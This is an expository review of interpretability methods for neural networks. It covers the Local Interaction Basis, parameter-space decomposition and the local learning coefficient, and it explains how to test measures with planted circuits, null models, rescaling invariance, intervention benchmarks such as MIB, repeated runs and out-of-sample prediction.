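Degeneracy makes a network harder to interpret because its weights and activations contain structure that has no effect on the output. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to remove some of this structure by choosing new coordinates for each layer. They worked backwards from the last layer:

1. Find the principal components of the layer's activations, discard those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
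2. For every example, compute the Jacobian from these coordinates to the next layer's new coordinates. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix. Unlike averaging, stacking doesn't let effects with opposite signs cancel.
3. Rotate the coordinates to line up with the input directions that this matrix stretches most and least (its right singular vectors). Discard directions with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by their singular values.

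The discarded directions correspond to dependent activations and dependent gradients. The rotation was meant to make the links between layers sparse, so that each coordinate affects only a few coordinates in the next layer. The researchers measured the strength of each link with integrated gradients, then removed the weakest links until performance dropped. They compared the results with those from ordinary principal components.

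The method had some success on small networks. On five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, it needed fewer links than principal components did across the attention layer in all five, but across the MLP layer in only three. On five small image classifiers, it needed fewer links at every layer. In the classifier examined most closely, 25 links between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

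In each layer of the classifiers, the method also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. Setting the coordinate along this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention gives the network extra help by supplying the correct category, so the gain shows only that the network uses the direction, which may also have other functions.

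The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the links with either set of coordinates before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new coordinates had only a slight, noisy advantage. The first four new coordinates tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning. In a much smaller model, TinyStories-1M, the new coordinates made links consistently sparser in the attention and MLP layers, but the researchers considered the improvement too small for their purposes.

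The researchers at Apollo Research suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so no set of perpendicular axes can separate them all. A reader commenting on Apollo's summary of the work suggested that saturated attention might have hidden important gradients. One of the researchers doubted this, because evaluating gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results.

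Several of the same researchers then turned from activations to weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. This recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the components so that the model would still work when supposedly unnecessary ones were removed, even in combinations chosen to do the most damage. A weight matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which avoids the limit that probably made the Local Interaction Basis fail.

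### The local learning coefficient

Counting directions with zero curvature can overstate how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. For example, the loss w1²·w2² has no curvature in any direction at w1 = w2 = 0, so the count is two. Either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a measure of flatness that handles such cases.

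The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the range of acceptable weights along an ordinary bowl-shaped direction becomes 10 times narrower, which adds ½ to λ. A free direction keeps its full range and adds nothing. Doubling λ therefore gives an effective number of weights, and a lower number means a flatter solution. For w1²·w2², the effective number is 1, while the Hessian alone would give 0.

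Researchers estimate the LLC by taking small, noisy gradient steps around the trained weights. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tests this method on a known case, a network that multiplies a 100×r matrix by an r×100 matrix. The network has 200r weights, but the product has only r(200 − r) degrees of freedom. Across 20 values of r from 1 to 100, the estimates closely followed a quadratic curve that peaked at r = 100, as this formula predicts.

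Researchers became interested in the LLC as a possible way to detect when a network forms a new circuit, a group of components that together perform a function. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the LLC estimate through training, including at points that may not be minima, where the LLC itself is undefined. Barez and colleagues report that changes in the estimate coincide with recognisable stages in a transformer's development. However, researchers matched the changes to these stages only after training, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a stage.

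A 2026 test on small ReLU networks gave mixed results. The networks compressed several features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. Only about a quarter of 20 training runs with identical settings showed a clean jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from about 1.81 to 2. In those runs, the local learning coefficient (LLC) was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

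But the LLC drifted about three times as much under another setting, in which the network kept two features and had no such transition. The LLC signal also coincided with the late jump in rank, long after the features had emerged. These networks are tiny, so larger models may behave differently, but a change in the LLC alone is poor evidence that a circuit has formed. It is even weaker evidence about information flow, because one number for the whole network can't show which layer merged two inputs, or whether the flatness has some other cause.

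## Testing whether a measure is right

Researchers argued for years over binned mutual information before they realized that it tracked how activations cluster. A few routine tests can expose such problems sooner. A researcher can try a measure on a network with a known mechanism, compare it with a null model, and check that irrelevant changes to the weights don't affect it. The researcher can also compare it with the results of interventions, repeat it on new data, and use it to make predictions. Passing one test is not enough, and the tests sometimes disagree.

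### Networks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct answer a measure should give for an ordinary trained network. One solution is to test the measure on a network built to run a chosen algorithm. The tool Tracr compiles short programs directly into transformer weights. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. A measure that works on a compiled network may therefore fail on one that learned its weights.

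Gupta and colleagues instead trained small transformers to follow a planted algorithm:

1. Assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the transformer.
2. Run two inputs. Swap one step's value between them in the algorithm, and swap the matching activation in the transformer.
3. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the algorithm's.
4. Swap the activations of unassigned components too, and penalise any change in the output.

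Without step 4, unassigned components performed part of the computation. The collection has 86 networks, one of which runs a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for sentences about Mary and John.

The team used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, using circuits people had found by hand, did not show which of the two was better. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, which scores each connection with gradients averaged along a path. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient, did poorly. That may be partly due to the benchmark, because these networks had unusually small gradients, possibly from being trained until every swap worked.

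The planted circuit is also an imperfect answer key, because setting components outside it to zero sometimes changed the output, although replacing them with averages did not. Each network is also tiny and performs a single task. Success on this benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that a method works on large models, but failure is a stronger reason to doubt the method, at least if it doesn't depend on gradients.

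### Null models

A measure can give an impressive result that comes entirely from the architecture or the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random ones, either across the whole network at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in one layer at a time. If the saliency map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the classifier learned. A second test compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

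According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the tests showed that two popular methods did not depend on the weights or the training data. One was guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through each ReLU.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed this verdict, using images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed from those for a random network, so it passed. The original test is hard to interpret when an image contains only one object, because a trained network and a random one may both respond to it.

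A saliency method may also pass the weight-randomisation test without explaining the network's output. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. The paper suggests that randomisation may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. The noise could then change a map even if the original map explained nothing.

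The right null model depends on the claim. Random weights test whether training produced an effect, as in the comparison of OLMo's Jacobians before and after training. A random set of components of the same size tests whether particular components matter, which is one of the checks in *MechRL* (2026). Failing a null test may refute only part of a claim. For example, random encoders preserved their input about as well as trained ones, so training was not why they preserved it, but the recoverability scores still described the layers correctly.

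### Rescaling without changing the function

For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). We can therefore multiply a ReLU layer's incoming weights and biases by c, divide the next layer's weights by c, and leave every output of the network unchanged. A measure of what the network computes should have the same value before and after this rescaling.

| Measure | Effect of the rescaling |
|---|---|
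| Exact mutual information between input and layer | None |
| Mutual information with fixed noise or fixed bins | Same as dividing the noise or bin width by c |
| Linear probe with unrestricted weights | None |
| Linear probe with capped or penalised weights | Can change |
| Gradient with respect to the layer's activations | Divided by c |
| Hessian with respect to the layer's activations | Divided by c² |
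| Jacobian into the layer | Multiplied by c |
| Jacobian out of the layer | Divided by c |
| Jacobian across both steps | None |
| Exact effect of a patch | None |
| Attribution patching estimate, g·δ | None |
| Number of flat weight directions at a perfect fit | None |

If rescaling a layer makes δ larger, the gradient g shrinks by the same factor, so the estimate g·δ does not change. Because the size of g depends on the scale, comparing raw gradient sizes between layers can rank them by an arbitrary choice of units.

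A harder test gives each neuron its own c, which can change a Jacobian's effective rank even though a common factor cannot. In the toy network, multiplying h2 by 100 turns the hidden layer into (x1, x2). The output stays the same because it doesn't depend on h2, but the effective rank of the Jacobian into that layer rises from 1.001 to 2. The Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed avoid this particular problem because they run from one residual stream to the next, so any rescaling inside a block cancels out.

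Many language models don't use ReLU, but their attention heads allow the same test. Multiplying a head's value vectors by c and dividing its output weights by c changes nothing downstream.

Invariance alone is weak evidence that a measure is right, since a measure that gives every network the same value is also invariant. Exact mutual information is invariant too, although it doesn't distinguish most trained networks from random ones. Sometimes a measure should change. If real noise enters a layer, larger activations are less affected by it, so a noise-based measure should change when the activations are scaled up.

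### Agreement with interventions

If a measure is supposed to identify what the network uses, its scores should predict what happens when someone intervenes on it. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is a standard version of this test. It covers four language models and four kinds of task: choosing the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, such as the same sentence with different names.

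A method scores every connection in the model. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring fraction k, replaces everything else with its value from the counterfactual prompt, and computes

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the difference between the logits of the two competing answers and "empty" means that everything has been replaced. It repeats this for ten values of k, from 0.1% to 100%, and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, so it rewards components that push towards the correct answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, so it rewards matching the full model, and 0 is perfect.

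The first column of the table shows how well each method separated the connections of a planted circuit from the rest in a separate network, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other columns give CMD for the task of choosing a name.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
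| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (input version) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The information flow routes method, which involves no intervention, did worse than random scores on Gemma and Llama. It beat them on most of the other tasks, but this is a poor result for a method meant to show which routes matter.

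Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the strongest entries in a 2025 competition on the benchmark averaged several methods' scores or discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples. By September 2026, Matryoshka attribution, which trains its scores, led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

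A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model would have a CPR of 1. These circuits have a CPR of 5.6, so on average they move the logit difference 5.6 times as far as the model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose the correct answer. The distance between f and 1 must then average at least 4.6, so their CMD would be far worse than the roughly 0.7 that random circuits score. The training also maximised the same logit difference that CPR measures. The record is good evidence that the method finds components that promote the right answer, but it doesn't show that the circuits explain the model's normal behaviour.

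Arora and colleagues acknowledge that f has no upper limit. They also point out that half of the CPR score comes from circuits that keep more than half of the model, so even a random ordering scores about 0.25. They propose an alternative, compactness, which averages the share of prompts where the circuit still favors the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their standard method scored higher than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly lower for others.

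#### When the intervention misleads

Removing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this could make a worse circuit look better. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, scoring how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts and measuring how often each circuit gave the model's answer on another.

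When comparing pairs of circuits found by four automated methods in language models, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13–24% of pairs. The average loss was only one or two percentage points, and with 100 test prompts some of those differences may be chance. The errors were harder to dismiss when the researchers edited a known circuit for comparing years and replaced the removed signals with zeros. The score then misranked 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points. The researchers also selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts, and restoring some of the model's original signals corrected 96 of them.

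The standard Geng and colleagues used for comparison has a weakness too, because they also measured the circuits' answers with the rest of the model replaced. Their results show that scores from different intervention tests can conflict, but they don't show which circuit the intact model uses.

### Repeating the measurement

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran EAP-IG many times on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the model's.

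| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections. That is far more than two small random circuits would share, which is almost none, but too little to support a claim about every connection. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

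Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each resulting circuit with a typical one from the set. The lowest overlap was 0.086 for comparing years and 0.071 for choosing names. The second figure is less worrying than it looks because none of the circuits for choosing names was good. They had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

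Some of the variation is real, since a typical connection's effect in GPT-2 varied between prompts by about half its average size even when the researchers measured it exactly. With plain attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

Rerunning the same code repeats any arbitrary choices in it, which can hide how much the result depends on them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that two versions of a model seemed to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. The audit checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) covers both ties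 and random seeds, and its own example, a toy account of the name-choosing circuit, fails both checks.

In 2024 Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues note that these tests take the circuit as fixed, so they don't show whether new data would have produced a different one.

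Repeatability also can't detect a consistent error. Attribution patching can underestimate the same saturated attention head on every dataset.

### Predicting something new

A measure is more convincing if it predicts a fact that nobody used to develop it, preferably about a different model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) partly meets this standard. Sun divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. For each group, Sun ranked about 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B by how much removing them would affect performance, then compared the rankings.

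A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a should use similar connections whichever number comes first. But the rankings differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and so did accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. The prediction is sensible, but the evidence is a correlation within one model, and the number of digits alone would also predict many of the errors. To pass this test, a measure should predict errors better than an obvious factor like that does.

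A correct prediction is weak evidence for a measure if it was nearly guaranteed. Arora and colleagues found that when two tasks had similar attribution scores, a circuit from one worked better on the other. This was likely to happen anyway, because similar scores select similar circuits. Everett found that a network's effective rank before training predicted whether it could learn to classify images, which is stronger evidence because it relates two separate facts.

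### Why the tests can disagree

In the benchmark table, exact patching of individual connections scores best on GPT-2 but worst on the planted circuit, where it does worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together. The planted result comes from a single small network, and random scores got 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little.

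The tests also have different standards of correctness. A planted-circuit test compares a measure with the components that were trained to do a job, whereas a patching test compares it with the effect of one change while everything else stays in place. If a network has two copies of a signal, the planted circuit includes both, but removing only one may have no effect. A measure that correctly reports the effect of single patches will then fail the planted-circuit test, so the choice of test should depend on what the measure is claimed to show.

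Agreement between two measures doesn't show that either is right, because they may share an error. Suppose each estimate is the sum of the true effect, with variance 1, a shared error, with variance 4, and its own error, with variance 1. If all of these are independent, the two measures have a correlation of 5/6, or 0.83, with each other, but each has a correlation of only 1/√6, or 0.41, with the true effect.

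Measures that use the same gradient are likely to share errors in this way, because they all miss whatever that gradient misses. In the toy network, the gradient and attribution patching both give h1 a low score, but flipping h1 reverses the output. Their matching scores count as only one piece of evidence, whereas agreement between a gradient method and exact patching is much stronger evidence, because exact patching doesn't use the gradient.

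### A protocol for a new measure

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of one layer's response to a subject's number, singular or plural, comes directly from an earlier layer. The proposed measure is

T(ℓ→m) = average of (d_m · J_m δ_ℓ) / ‖d_m‖².

For a pair of prompts that differ only in the subject's number, δ_ℓ is the difference in what layer ℓ adds to the residual stream. J_m is the Jacobian of layer m's addition with respect to its input, and d_m is the average difference in layer m's addition. A score of 0.4 would mean that layer ℓ directly supplies 40% of layer m's response. The method is attractive because one backward pass through layer m per prompt gives the scores for all earlier layers.

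The toy network shows the first problem. If the property is x1, the hidden layer supplies the output's whole response, so the answer should be 1, but T is 0.0009. If the property is x2, the output doesn't respond at all, and T is zero divided by zero. The researcher therefore has to exclude layers with almost no response and restrict the claim to links where the gradient is trustworthy. The reliability score of Zhang and Wang can select those, and it correctly rejects the first case. The rest of the protocol tests the narrower claim:

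1. Write down the claim before looking at the results. Here it is that T falls within 0.1 of the exact share for at least 90% of layer pairs with a reliability score below 0.3, and that at least half of all pairs qualify.
2. Train ten small transformers with the method of Gupta and colleagues, so that the subject's number passes from layer 1 to layer 3 while layer 2 does something else. T should be highest for the planted link in at least nine of them.
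3. Compute T in 20 copies of the language model with random weights, and compare the largest value in each copy with the largest in the trained model. If random weights did just as well, the trained model would beat all 20 only one time in 21, or about 5%. Using the largest value avoids the false alarms that would come from testing every pair of layers separately.
4. Shuffle the singular and plural labels within the prompt pairs. This shrinks d_m and makes T unstable, so compare only the top half of the formula. It should fall close to zero.
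5. Multiply every attention head's value vectors by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. T should change by no more than rounding error.
6. On 500 new prompt pairs, replace layer ℓ's contribution to layer m's input with its value from the other prompt, and run layer m again. The exact share is the resulting change along d_m, divided by the length of d_m. Repeat this with replacements from unrelated sentences. Agreement with attribution patching would not count, since it uses the same gradients.
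7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on ten copies of the model trained from different random seeds. Treat each copy as one observation, however many prompts it has processed. If s is the standard deviation across copies, the 95% interval for the average is the mean ± 2.26·s/√10. Report the variation from resampling prompts separately.
8. Freeze the formula and the thresholds, then choose a model from another family. Predict which link between layers will reduce accuracy most when someone blocks it, and test whether T predicts better than simply choosing the same relative depth as before.

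The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents the researcher from choosing ones that the results meet. The main claim is false if the whole 95% interval for the share of accurate pairs lies below 90%. If the interval includes 90%, the experiment needs more copies of the model. A failure at step 5 means the formula or the code is wrong. If random networks score as high as the trained one, T may still measure the link correctly, but the researcher can't say that training created the link. If the prediction at step 8 fails, the experiment has shown T to be useful only for the family of models in which it worked.
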